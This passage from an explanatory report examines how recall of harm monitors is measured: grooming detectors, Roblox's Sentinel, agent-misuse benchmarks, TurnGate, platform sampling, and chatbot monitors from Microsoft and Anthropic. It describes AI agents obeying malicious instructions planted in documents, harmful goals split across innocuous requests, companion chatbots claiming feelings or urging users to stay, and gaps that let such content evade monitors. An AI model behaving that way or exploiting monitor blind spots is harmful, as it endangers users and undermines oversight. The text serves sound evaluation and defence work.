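An and colleagues report 100% recall for the older monitor even under their stricter rule, because they count a warning on the wrong turn as a false alarm, not a miss. The monitor's warning came on a risky turn in only 22% of the grooming chats.

They interpret the 54 warnings as premature. Many probably were, since nearly half of the monitor's warnings came on turns with no link to grooming and another 29% on exchanges of personal information. But they judge each warning only by the turn where it appears, so a warning on a harmless message just after a risky one also fails, even though it is slightly late. The older monitor is especially likely to warn late in this way because it waits for several windows to agree.

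The false alarm rates look low partly because the harmless chats were short, averaging 36 turns compared with 2,050 for the grooming chats. If errors were independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 2.1% of 36-turn chats would flag about 45% of harmless 1,000-turn chats. The difference in length also raises recall, because a monitor has many chances to flag a 2,050-turn grooming chat by accident.

### Roblox's Sentinel

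Company systems can learn from real grooming cases, which academic researchers can rarely obtain. Matt Kaufman, chief safety officer of the gaming platform Roblox, told the Associated Press that its older filters looked at only a single line or a few lines of text, TechSpot reports. In late 2024, Roblox began running Sentinel, which follows each user's messages over time, and it released the code in 2025.

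Sentinel compares the meaning of each message with two collections of examples (Roblox, 2025). One contains ordinary chat from users with clean records, and the other contains about 13,000 examples that moderators had removed for endangering children. A message closer to the second collection gets a higher risk score, and Sentinel ignores messages that resemble neither. "Where are you from?" scores as risky because groomers often ask it, but the question alone is not enough for a flag.

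Averaging a user's message scores would hide a few worrying messages among many harmless ones, as it would in the running scores that some chatbot monitors keep. Sentinel therefore measures skewness, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. Suppose a user sends 18 messages that score 0.1 and two that score 0.9. The average is 0.18 and the skewness is 2.7. If the user sends another 180 messages that score 0.1, the average drops to 0.11 but the skewness rises to 9.8, so the two high-scoring messages stand out more.

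Skewness has the opposite weakness, because it would be zero if half of the user's messages scored 0.9, although the danger would be much greater. Roblox says that strong overall similarity to harmful chat can also trigger a flag, which should cover that case. A long run of mildly worrying messages could still escape both checks. Flagged cases go to trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, and their decisions add new examples to the two collections.

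In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives such reports. Roblox attributed 35% of the cases it detected in that period to Sentinel. That share was nearly 70% for the 12 months to 7 August 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. S&P Global cites Kaufman as saying that algorithms flagged 75% of what Roblox sends to the centre before any user had complained.

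Each of these percentages is a share of the cases Roblox found, not of all the cases on the platform, so none of them measures recall. Suppose Roblox detects 1,000 cases and Sentinel accounts for 700 of them. Sentinel's recall would be 50% if there were 1,400 real cases and 10% if there were 7,000, but the published share would be 70% either way. The rise from 35% to 70% could mean Sentinel improved, but it could also mean users reported less or Roblox's other systems found fewer cases. Roblox also doesn't say how many flags its analysts rejected or how many messages a groomer had typically sent before a flag.

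Outside evidence confirms that children have been harmed but doesn't give Sentinel's miss rate. In a letter announcing a US Senate investigation of Roblox, Hawley and Durbin (2026) write that police have arrested numerous people over the past decade for serious crimes against children they met through the platform. Many of those cases may predate Sentinel. Calculating a miss rate from the later ones would require knowing whether Sentinel had flagged the adult, and when.

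Roblox has published recall for another product, its voice safety classifier, which catches 61% of violations at a 1% false alarm rate, according to PocketGamer.biz. Open Source For You reports that in one test, the second version of Sentinel had an AUROC of 0.894 with default settings and 0.996 with the best of 324 combinations of settings. Settings chosen because they scored best on one dataset will usually do worse on new data, and a monitor with a high AUROC can still have low recall, as CRA-Net did. ROOST, which distributes open safety tools, says the new version includes software that lets other platforms test Sentinel on their own labelled chats. Those tests could measure recall, but only for grooming that the platform had already found and labelled.

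### The harm window

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives credit for a flag within an interval of the conversation. Requiring a flag at a single correct turn is often too strict, and accepting one anywhere in the conversation is too generous. The benchmark, built at Oxford, contains 6,219 transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that can send emails, open files and use other software. In some harmful transcripts, a user spreads a harmful goal over several ordinary-looking requests. In others, the agent obeys a malicious instruction in a document or message it reads.

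The harm window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it takes the action that carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and completes the user's plan at message 68 by sending off stolen data. A first flag from message 25 to message 68 is timely. A flag at message 1 would have no basis, and one at message 71 would be too late to stop anything.

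Ordinary recall is then the sum of the shares of harmful transcripts whose first flag was early, timely or late. Only timely first flags receive credit. A later flag inside the window doesn't make up for an early one, because in live use the first flag would already have stopped the agent.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups. Fourteen gave written instructions to a general language model, and three used guard models. The table shows four of the 17, all running on the same model, for the transcripts in which a user spreads out the harmful goal. Each monitor was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

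| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUROC | Recall | Timely recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's newest message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole prefix | The intent behind all the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole prefix | The agent's newest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations picked from the prefix | The agent's behaviour | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUROC had the lowest timely recall. Nearly all of the gap between recall and timely recall came from flags raised too early. The researchers chose each monitor's threshold separately for the two measures, each time picking the one that scored best on the test data. With thresholds set on other transcripts, timely recall fell by another 12 points on average.

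The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found harmful content before all but one, so early flags were not usually random errors. Many fell on preparatory steps. The monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. Adjusting for this made its timing about as good as that of the monitor that judged the newest action. Allowing every monitor to be four messages early raised timely recall by 14 to 27 points, but it was still well below ordinary recall.

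Timing was much easier when the harm began abruptly. When the agent obeyed a malicious instruction in something it had read, the monitor that judged its newest action had a timely recall of 95%. The monitor that judged the intent behind the tasks did barely better than chance on these transcripts, with an AUROC of 0.52. These results suggest that gradual harm, such as grooming or growing dependence on a companion chatbot, will be among the hardest to flag at the right time.

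The benchmark also includes transcripts in which the agent refuses. When it refused at the point where it would otherwise have first done something harmful, with most of the models tested, monitors told to judge its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts. The monitors were reacting to the danger being discussed as well as to what the agent did.

The position of the window is uncertain. A language model wrote all the agents' messages in the transcripts with spread-out requests, and another decided where the harm began. When a second model also labelled 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same message as the first labeller in 67.5% of cases. The median window for these transcripts was only ten messages wide, so a small disagreement about where the harm began could turn some early flags into timely ones.

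### Stopping a reply before the user sees it

A chatbot's operator can stop a harmful message before it reaches the user. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate that reads the conversation and the chatbot's next reply before the user sees it. TurnGate either passes the reply or blocks it and ends the conversation. It aims to block the first reply that would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful goal.

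Whether a conversation becomes dangerous depends on the chatbot as well as the user. Two users can ask the same questions and get different answers, and the conversation becomes dangerous only if the chatbot answers with usable detail. A monitor that reads only the users' messages can't tell the two conversations apart, so it must block both or let both through.

Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones on similar technical subjects. Each harmful conversation stops at the target turn, so a monitor that hasn't blocked by then has missed it. The project's results page, TurnGate (2026), gives separate rates for misses and early blocks.

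| Monitor | Missed | Blocked early | Blocked at the target turn | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |
| Same base model, supervised training only | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with written instructions | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B with written instructions | 4.5% | 63.8% | 31.7% | 97.7% |
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

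gpt-oss-120B would have the highest ordinary recall, at 95.5%, but it also blocked almost every harmless conversation. TurnGate's recall would be 82.3%, with half of that coming from early blocks. Adding reinforcement learning, with rewards based on when TurnGate blocked, cut misses by about 20 points compared with supervised training alone. Blocks at the target turn rose by only 7 points, so most of the drop in misses came from additional early blocks.

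Those blocks often came very early. TurnGate's results include a score that gives an early block partial credit based on how far the conversation had progressed, which implies that the average early block came a little less than halfway to the target turn. Many users would have lost several answers that were still safe to give. An operator worried mainly about a dangerous answer getting out may accept this in exchange for fewer misses. The 16.6% block rate on harmless conversations is harder to accept, although these conversations were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, and ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms.

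### From grooming monitors to chatbot monitors

Grooming monitors and chatbot monitors both look for rare harm that may build up over many harmless-looking messages. Testing either kind requires complete harmless conversations that are as long as the harmful ones, and the grooming datasets lack these. The two-step rule, the skewness score and the division of recall into early, timely and late flags could all work for chatbot monitors with little change.

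Misses are easier to measure in grooming research than in chatbot monitoring because police investigations and convictions can identify a groomer whether or not a monitor flagged the chat. The decoy chats in the research data, for instance, come from cases against convicted adults. Most harmful chatbot conversations never lead to an investigation, so the reference labels usually come from people or models reading the same text as the monitor.

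Sentinel also benefits from following one user across many chats. An adult who approaches ten children leaves evidence in ten conversations, which the monitor can combine. A chatbot talks to millions of people, so combining all of its replies would provide little information about any one conversation. A chatbot monitor would have to combine evidence by user instead, which helps if the user is seeking dangerous information or is at risk. It helps less if the harm comes from a fault in the chatbot, because the same fault may affect thousands of users once each.

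Timing matters more, and is easier to define, when a monitor can withhold a reply. Sentinel works from one-minute snapshots of chat and passes its flags to analysts, so its flags normally come after the other person could have read the message. To prevent a harmful chatbot reply from doing harm, a monitor must block it before delivery, and a flag even one turn later is too late. The monitor therefore has to decide while the user waits, without time to collect ten more windows or ask an analyst.

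This deadline doesn't apply when the danger is in the user's own messages. If someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the operator has nothing to withhold, and the chatbot may never do anything harmful. In that case, the Oxford harm window would never open, and any flag would count as a false alarm even though the operator wants a quick flag. For this kind of monitor, the delay between the user's first sign of risk and the flag is a more useful measure than timely recall.

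Withholding replies also makes live monitors harder to evaluate. When a monitor blocks a reply and ends the conversation, nobody learns whether later turns would have become harmful. An early block on a dangerous conversation looks the same as a false alarm on a harmless one. Researchers can tell the two apart by running the monitor on recorded conversations that continued to the end, as they do in these benchmarks. An operator could do the same with live traffic by recording the monitor's flags without blocking any replies, but for serious harms that would mean delivering replies the monitor had correctly flagged as dangerous.

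## How social platforms estimate the harmful posts they missed

Like anyone testing a chatbot monitor, social platforms can easily check what their filters flagged, but not what the filters let through. Reviewers can measure precision by reading a few hundred flagged posts and counting the harmful ones. To measure recall, they also have to find the harmful posts the filters missed, which are scattered among far more harmless ones. If one unflagged post in 500 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them will find about two.

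User reports help only a little, because people report only what they see and object to. Members of a hateful group, for example, are unlikely to report each other's posts. Some of the largest platforms therefore have reviewers label random samples of what people view.

### Prevalence and the violative view rate

Meta estimates the prevalence of rule-breaking content on Facebook and Instagram, which it defines as the share of all content views that go to such content. It samples views, so a post that 1,000 people see is 1,000 times as likely to enter the sample as a post that one person sees. Facebook (2019) compared the measure to testing the air for nitrogen dioxide, since both measure what people are exposed to.

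Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reported that violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, and adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08%. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the share of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules, excluding spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020.

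Both measures count only the harm that got through, so neither is recall. Suppose 0.5% of views on one platform would be of harmful posts without a filter, and its filter prevents 90% of those views. On a second platform, the share would be 0.1%, and the filter prevents 50%. Prevalence is 0.05% on both, although the first filter is far better.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that a company could calculate recall by dividing the violations it acted on by its estimate of all violations. They suspect that large companies do this privately. Outsiders can't do it with Meta's published figures, because Meta counts removals in posts and prevalence in views. A post that Meta removes adds to prevalence only the harmful views it received before removal, which could be zero or 10,000.

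Prevalence can also change while the filter stays the same. Meta attributes a rise of 0.05 percentage points in violent content in the first half of 2026 to real-world events. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), an earlier rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, appeared to come from better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta has also begun using AI tools to help measure prevalence. If those tools resemble the ones that remove posts, they may miss the same content, and the estimate would then leave it out.

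Meta's samples exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, the part of its business most like a chatbot conversation.

### The proactive rate

Meta also publishes a proactive rate, which *Proactive rate* defines as the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before a user reported it. Meta acknowledges that the rate leaves out harm that nobody found, so it does not measure recall. The percentages Roblox published for Sentinel have the same limitation.

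The proactive rate can be much higher than recall. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, gave a proactive rate of more than 97% for hate speech, up from 23.6% when the company first reported it. In March 2021, Facebook employees estimated that its automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views. The Wall Street Journal reviewed the internal documents containing this estimate, and Fox Business summarised them in *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*.

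A platform's own systems can find most of the hateful posts it removes while the platform still misses most of the hateful posts on its site. Suppose a platform has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 50, of which its own systems found 48 and users reported two. Its proactive rate is 96%, but it has removed only 5% of the hateful posts. The wording of public statements can hide this difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasts an internal estimate that Facebook removed less than 5% of all hate speech with Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that it removed 94% of the hate speech "it finds". Both figures could be correct. When YouTube announced its view rate, it also claimed that automated flagging detected 94% of "all violative content". That figure is more likely a share of the videos YouTube removed, because calculating a share of all violating videos would require an estimate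 of those it missed, and the announcement gives none.

Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, objected that counting removals leaves out much of what the company does. When its systems flag a post as possible hate speech but the evidence is too weak to remove it, the company may show it to fewer people. He also pointed out that hate speech made up only about 0.05% of views. His objection is fair when it comes to how much hate speech users see. It also means that the 3% to 5% estimate isn't quite the recall of the detection systems, since they may have flagged some posts that weren't removed. But the proactive rate still doesn't show how much the systems miss, and Rosen himself wrote that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

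The proactive rate can rise because a company handles fewer complaints. According to the internal documents, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made its automated systems look more successful in the public statistics.

### Estimating recall from unflagged items

To estimate recall directly, a platform can check two samples, one of flagged items and one of unflagged items. The first gives the number of harmful items caught, and the second gives an estimate of the number missed:

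estimated misses = unflagged items × (harmful items in the sample ÷ sample size)

recall = harmful items caught ÷ (harmful items caught + estimated misses)

Suppose a filter processes 1,000,000 items and flags 10,000 with a precision of 60%. It has caught 6,000 harmful items and left 990,000 unflagged. Reviewers read a random sample of 5,000 unflagged items and find ten harmful ones. The estimated number of misses is 990,000 × 10/5,000 = 1,980, so the estimated recall is 6,000/(6,000 + 1,980), or about 75%.

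Although the reviewers read 5,000 items, the estimate depends on the ten harmful posts they found, and another sample might have contained six or 15. The 95% confidence interval for the average number per sample is 4.8 to 18.4. This means the platform missed between about 950 and 3,640 posts, so recall could be anywhere from 62% to 86%. Halving the width of this range would take a sample roughly four times as large.

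The range covers only random sampling error, and labelling mistakes can matter just as much. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless item in 1,000 as harmful, about five of the ten items they marked harmful will be mistakes. Correcting for these mistakes would lower the estimated number of misses to 990 and raise recall to 86%. Meta may have two people label each sampled item, with a third to settle disagreements.

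Recall is even harder to estimate for rarer harms. If a sample of 5,000 contains no harmful items, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06% (95% confidence), or 594 misses in this example. If the filter had caught 100 harmful items, its recall could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. Meta has the same difficulty with rare categories such as terrorist propaganda, and sometimes publishes only an upper limit on their prevalence.

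### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A platform can estimate its misses more precisely from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Items that score just below the filter's threshold are more likely to be harmful than items far below it. In stratified sampling, the platform divides the unflagged items into groups by score, takes a separate random sample from each group, and scales up each result by the size of the group.

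Suppose 40,000 of the 990,000 unflagged items scored just below the threshold. The reviewers take 1,000 of their 5,000 items from this group and the other 4,000 from the remaining 950,000.

| Group | Items | Sampled | Harmful in sample | Items each find represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 1,000 | 38 | 40 | 1,520 |
| Far below the threshold | 950,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 237.5 | 475 |
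| Total | 990,000 | 5,000 | 40 | – | 1,995 |

The estimate is almost the same as before, but it is now based on 40 finds instead of ten. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, drops by about a third, from 626 misses to 414. Without the reweighting, 40 finds in 5,000 would give an estimate of 7,920 misses, which is far too high because the reviewers deliberately looked where harm was common.

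YouTube uses this method for its violative view rate. Google commissioned and funded a review of the procedure by the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021) explains that YouTube sorts views into four groups by the video's risk score and puts views of videos without a score in a fifth. People label thousands of sampled views a day, and YouTube adjusts each group's sample size according to how many violations it has recently found there.

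Barnett tested the approach on an invented population in which 0.2% of views broke the rules. The riskiest group had 1% of the views but a quarter of the violations, and it made up 6.4% of the sample. With 4,000 labels, the standard error was 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would have needed about 6,900 labels to reach the same standard error. Barnett endorsed YouTube's method, but he had no access to the underlying data and did not assess the classifier or the quality of the labels.

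Wei and colleagues also found in simulations that stratified sampling reduces the number of items that must be reviewed to estimate recall. Its benefit depends on how well the scores separate likely misses from the rest. In the example above, about two-thirds of the remaining variance comes from the two harmful items far below the threshold. If a filter doesn't recognise some kind of harm, that harm will get low scores and end up in the largest and most thinly sampled group. The estimate will still be right on average, but any one sample could easily contain no examples of that harm. Sorting the items with a different classifier can help. YouTube's sorting classifier, for example, is designed to identify potential harm broadly.

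### Testing Twitch's filter with known messages

Researchers outside a company usually can't sample its unflagged content, but they can send messages they have already labelled and see which ones get through. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) used this method to test AutoMod, the tool that streamers on the video platform Twitch use to filter their live chats.

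The researchers set up private streams so that nobody else would see the messages. One bot posted more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, a second recorded the comments that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those AutoMod held back. The filters for misogyny and for hate based on disability, sex and sexuality, and race and religion were all at their strictest setting.

| Source of the messages | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
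|---|---|---|
| SBIC: social media posts | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate: examples written to fool hate-speech classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen: machine-written statements, with hate that is mostly implicit | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus: posts from Twitter | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

AutoMod's best recall was on DynaHate, where it caught 41% of the hateful messages. But it also blocked 41% of the harmless ones, so it did no better there than a filter that blocked messages at random.

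The errors suggest that AutoMod relied heavily on offensive words. Nearly 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity. When the researchers added slurs to 110 of the missed messages, AutoMod blocked all 110. They also had a language model write harmless sentences containing sensitive terms, for example in an educational context. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these at the strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one, although Twitch's guidelines allow such terms when the intent is clearly positive.

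AutoMod also appears to be a stateless monitor, meaning that it judges each message without using context. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones, so the harmless messages didn't make the hateful ones harder to detect.

The audit shows some practical limits of testing from outside. Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, and the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts. Some messages reached neither of the recording bots, probably because an undocumented earlier filter had removed them. Many Twitch channels also have human moderators, who may remove messages that AutoMod misses.

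### Planted tests and random samples

A planted test like the Twitch audit avoids the search for rare misses because the researchers already know which messages are harmful. A thousand planted examples of a rare threat give a precise recall figure for those examples, whereas a random sample of 5,000 real messages might not contain any. But the figure applies only to the mix of messages the researchers chose. Suppose a filter catches 90% of explicit hate and 7% of implicit hate. Its recall is 73% on a platform where 80% of the hate is explicit, but 24% on one where only 20% is. AutoMod's overall miss rate of 78% in the audit is therefore not an estimate of the share of hate it misses in ordinary Twitch chats.

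A random sample reflects the platform's real mix of posts, including kinds of harm that no test designer thought of. A company could combine the two methods by sampling to estimate how common each kind of harm is and planting examples to measure recall on each. The result would be reliable only if the planted examples closely resembled real ones.

Planted tests are also better at showing when a filter has changed, because researchers can send the same messages again. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, did this every two weeks, submitting Wikipedia text on 421 topics to OpenAI's moderation tool and to chatbots from OpenAI and DeepSeek. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing to repeat much more of the text about Israel, a change OpenAI had not announced. The texts were encyclopedia articles, so most of these refusals were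 probably false alarms. Repeating the test with harmful messages would track recall in the same way, whereas a change in prevalence could come from the filter, its users or events in the news.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish information about their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report at least every six months. Most others report once a year, and small firms are generally exempt.

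The Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that accuracy in the literal sense, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when harm is rare. The filter in the worked example raised 4,000 false alarms and missed an estimated 1,980 harmful posts in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.4%, compared with 99.2% for a filter that never flags anything.

An error rate can be just as uninformative, depending on what the platform divides by. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals was a mistake, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts was removed by mistake. Both figures measure the same mistaken removals, and neither includes the harmful posts that Meta missed.

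Wei and colleagues propose interpreting accuracy as precision and recall, partly because the two kinds of error affect different rights. False alarms interfere with freedom of expression, while misses can leave discriminatory content online. A combined score such as F1 would not show which error a platform was making.

In the early reports, each platform interpreted the requirements in its own way, according to an analysis from HIIG, a German internet research institute. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, which include a section on automated moderation and its accuracy. The largest platforms' first reports using these templates covered the second half of 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. The templates make the figures easier to compare, but a platform's figures can show what it missed only if it has looked for harm in content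 it didn't flag.

Other data in the reports can't show how many harmful posts a platform missed. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses the number of appeals, and the share that succeed, to examine whether a jump in Meta's removals came from blocking more innocent posts. Appeals are evidence of false alarms, but a harmful post that nobody noticed doesn't lead to one. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) checks Instagram's disclosures for inconsistencies, which could expose misreporting. But if Instagram never looked for the harmful posts it missed, its disclosures could be consistent and still omit them.

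It is also unclear how far these rules apply to chatbots. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Digital Services Act covers services that carry other people's content and defines moderation as action on content "provided by recipients of the service". A user's messages fit that wording more easily than replies written by the company's own model. The status of chatbots built into large search engines, such as Copilot in Bing, is unclear. The EU's AI Act covers the models behind chatbots, but according to Stanusch and colleagues it doesn't address content moderation.

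They argue that moderation is still a useful concept for chatbots, particularly for an added layer that blocks replies, as a monitor can. In their tests of Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini on election questions in ten languages, this blocking was highly inconsistent between languages, and they call for coherent rules and outside scrutiny. Extending the Digital Services Act's reporting duty to chatbots would force companies to publish some information about their monitors' errors. But a company could still report 99.4% accuracy for a monitor that missed a quarter of the harmful content, unless regulators also required an estimate of recall.

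## Recall figures from Microsoft and Anthropic

In autumn 2026, Microsoft's researchers reported that their chatbot monitor found 76% of the risky replies in a test set, and Anthropic reported 78% for a monitor that runs on live conversations with Claude. The two figures measure different things, because Microsoft scored its monitor against one person's labels and Anthropic scored its own against a more expensive monitor.

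### Eight risky behaviours, one reply at a time

Whether an affectionate reply harms someone depends on the user and on what the chatbot has said over the past weeks, and a monitor often has access to neither. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft team therefore monitors for eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, rather than trying to detect the harm itself. The team chose these behaviours partly because each can appear in a single reply.

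In four of the behaviours, the chatbot claims to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body or to feel emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay because it needs the company, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user spy on someone. The definitions are narrow, so "I miss you" counts as claiming an emotion but "I'm happy to help" doesn't.

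An operator would then add up the flags over a conversation or a longer period. In the earlier example of the man who stopped seeing his friends, the monitor would flag the chatbot's remark that it would miss their chat, but not its remark that a quiet night in is fine. The monitor reads only the chatbot's replies, which protects the user's privacy but means it misses the invitations he turned down. Akpinar and colleagues do not determine which patterns of flags predict harm, because that would require a study that follows users over time.

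To get training data, the team used software that turned each definition into 700 single prompts and 300 scenarios of up to six turns. They filtered these, sent the rest to three chatbots and collected 47,062 replies. A language model, usually GPT-5.4.2, judged each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. Only 2.7% of the 373,873 labels were positive, because most prompts targeted one behaviour and many failed to provoke it.

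One person then labelled 644 of the replies, which the team had selected to include enough examples of the rare behaviours. The model's labels matched this person's 92.4% of the time. The final test used 30% of the 644 replies, or roughly 190, so the published recall depends on a small set and one person's judgement. There is also no way to tell how often a second person would have disagreed.

### A cheap classifier and an expensive judge

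The best monitor in the test was a cascade, which uses a simple classifier to filter replies for a language-model judge that costs more to run. The classifier scores each reply for each behaviour, and anything above a threshold goes to the judge. The team set the threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the positives in a separate set of human-labelled replies. The cascade raises a flag only if the judge also detects the behaviour.

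| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Judge alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0% |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 73% |

These figures are averages over the eight behaviours, some of which were much harder to detect than others. No monitor in the study had an F1 score above 0.58 for claims of emotion.

Requiring two models to agree removes false alarms, but it can't recover anything that either model misses. If the classifier sent 90% of the positives to the judge and the judge caught 78% of those, the cascade's recall would be about 0.70, but the actual figure was 0.76. The classifier may have sent more than 90% in the final test, and the two models probably also tended to miss the same replies. That would be unsurprising, since the classifier learned from the judge's labels.

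The cascade saves more judge calls in ordinary traffic, where few replies look suspicious. On 10,066 replies from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that *LongGuard* used as filler, it needed 97.1% fewer calls. According to the paper, the cascade flagged 1.5% of these replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%. These two figures are probably swapped, because the cascade flags a reply only if the judge also flags it, so it should not flag more replies than the judge alone.

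Akpinar and colleagues also ran the monitors on Replika conversations from *AICompanionBench* and on conversations from DelusionEval, a collection about chatbot behaviour linked to delusions. On a small public part of DelusionEval, 96.6% of the cascade's flags were correct. On the Replika conversations, its estimated precision was 76.3%, averaged over six behaviours. In both cases people checked only replies that a monitor had flagged, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the results can't be used to estimate recall. The recall figure of 0.76 applies only to replies that the team's own prompts had provoked.

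The Replika test suggests that the cascade could be missing a lot in role-play. Used alone, the judge flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming a physical body, and most of those contained role-play narration, such as an action written between asterisks. The classifier flagged far fewer. Its training data had excluded prompts that asked for role-play, and the cascade passes the judge only the replies that the classifier flags. The cascade therefore missed many claims of embodiment, unless the judge was taking fiction literally, in which case the cascade was right to ignore them. The researchers don't settle which is true, and the answer matters for companion chatbots because role-play is a large part of what they do.

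### Flags that come in clusters

The larger version of DelusionEval keeps conversations in their original order, so Akpinar and colleagues could check whether flags came close together. They ran the cascade on 6,237 replies from 705 conversations. After flagging a behaviour in one reply, the cascade was between 3.6 times (claims of emotion) and 7.3 times (asking the user to stay) as likely as usual to flag the same behaviour in the next. Different behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply.

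When flags cluster, an operator should expect to flag fewer conversations. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of replies. If the flags were independent, 40% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. If a flag on one reply makes a flag on the next 7.3 times as likely as usual, and earlier replies have no effect, the share falls to 30% because the same number of flags falls in fewer conversations.

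Clustered flags are weaker evidence about whether errors cluster. The formulas for independent errors assume that a miss on one harmful turn doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. A chatbot that plays a devoted partner may declare its feelings in every reply, and even a monitor with independent errors would flag many of those replies in a row. To find out whether the misses cluster, someone would have to label the replies that the cascade didn't flag.

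Misses probably cluster, in which case conversation-level recall will be lower than the formula predicts. An operator that samples unflagged items, as social platforms do, could also use the clustering to find misses, by putting the replies near flagged ones in a separate group and sampling that group more heavily.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic has used its monitor since June 2026 and described it publicly in October. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain that the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation.

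The check takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation to reply, and the system reuses the stored results. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali news report, puts the extra computation at less than 2%, compared with about 24% for the company's earlier safeguards. In long conversations, self-assessment can therefore consider everything said so far without rereading it at each turn. According to Business Today, self-assessment covers a large part of Claude's traffic worldwide and every Claude model since Fable 5.

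Self-assessment is less independent than a separate monitor. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that small separate monitors understand less of a conversation but are isolated from whatever led the chatbot to give a bad answer. A chatbot that misjudged its reply while writing it may misjudge it again when assessing it. O’Shei expects operators to keep both kinds of check, and Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several. The company acknowledges that self-assessment can miss misuse, especially by people trying to avoid detection.

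Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that "a stronger prompted classifier" had flagged as potentially harmful. For high-priority conversations the figure was 94%, and the false alarm rate was 1%. The prompted classifier is a more expensive language model working from written instructions, so the 78% measures agreement between two monitors. Business Today reports it that way, but Prothom Alo presents it as the share of all harmful conversations that Claude caught.

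### The range of possible recall

The more harm the stronger classifier misses, the further the 78% could be from true recall. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and all its flags are correct. Out of 1,000 harmful conversations, it flags 800, and self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. Self-assessment may catch anywhere from none to all of the other 200, so its true recall is between 62% and 82%.

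More generally, if the stronger classifier catches a share *c* of all harm, the recall of self-assessment is between 0.78*c* and 0.78*c* + (1 − *c*).

| Harm caught by the stronger classifier | Lowest possible recall of self-assessment | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 79% |
| 80% | 62% | 82% |
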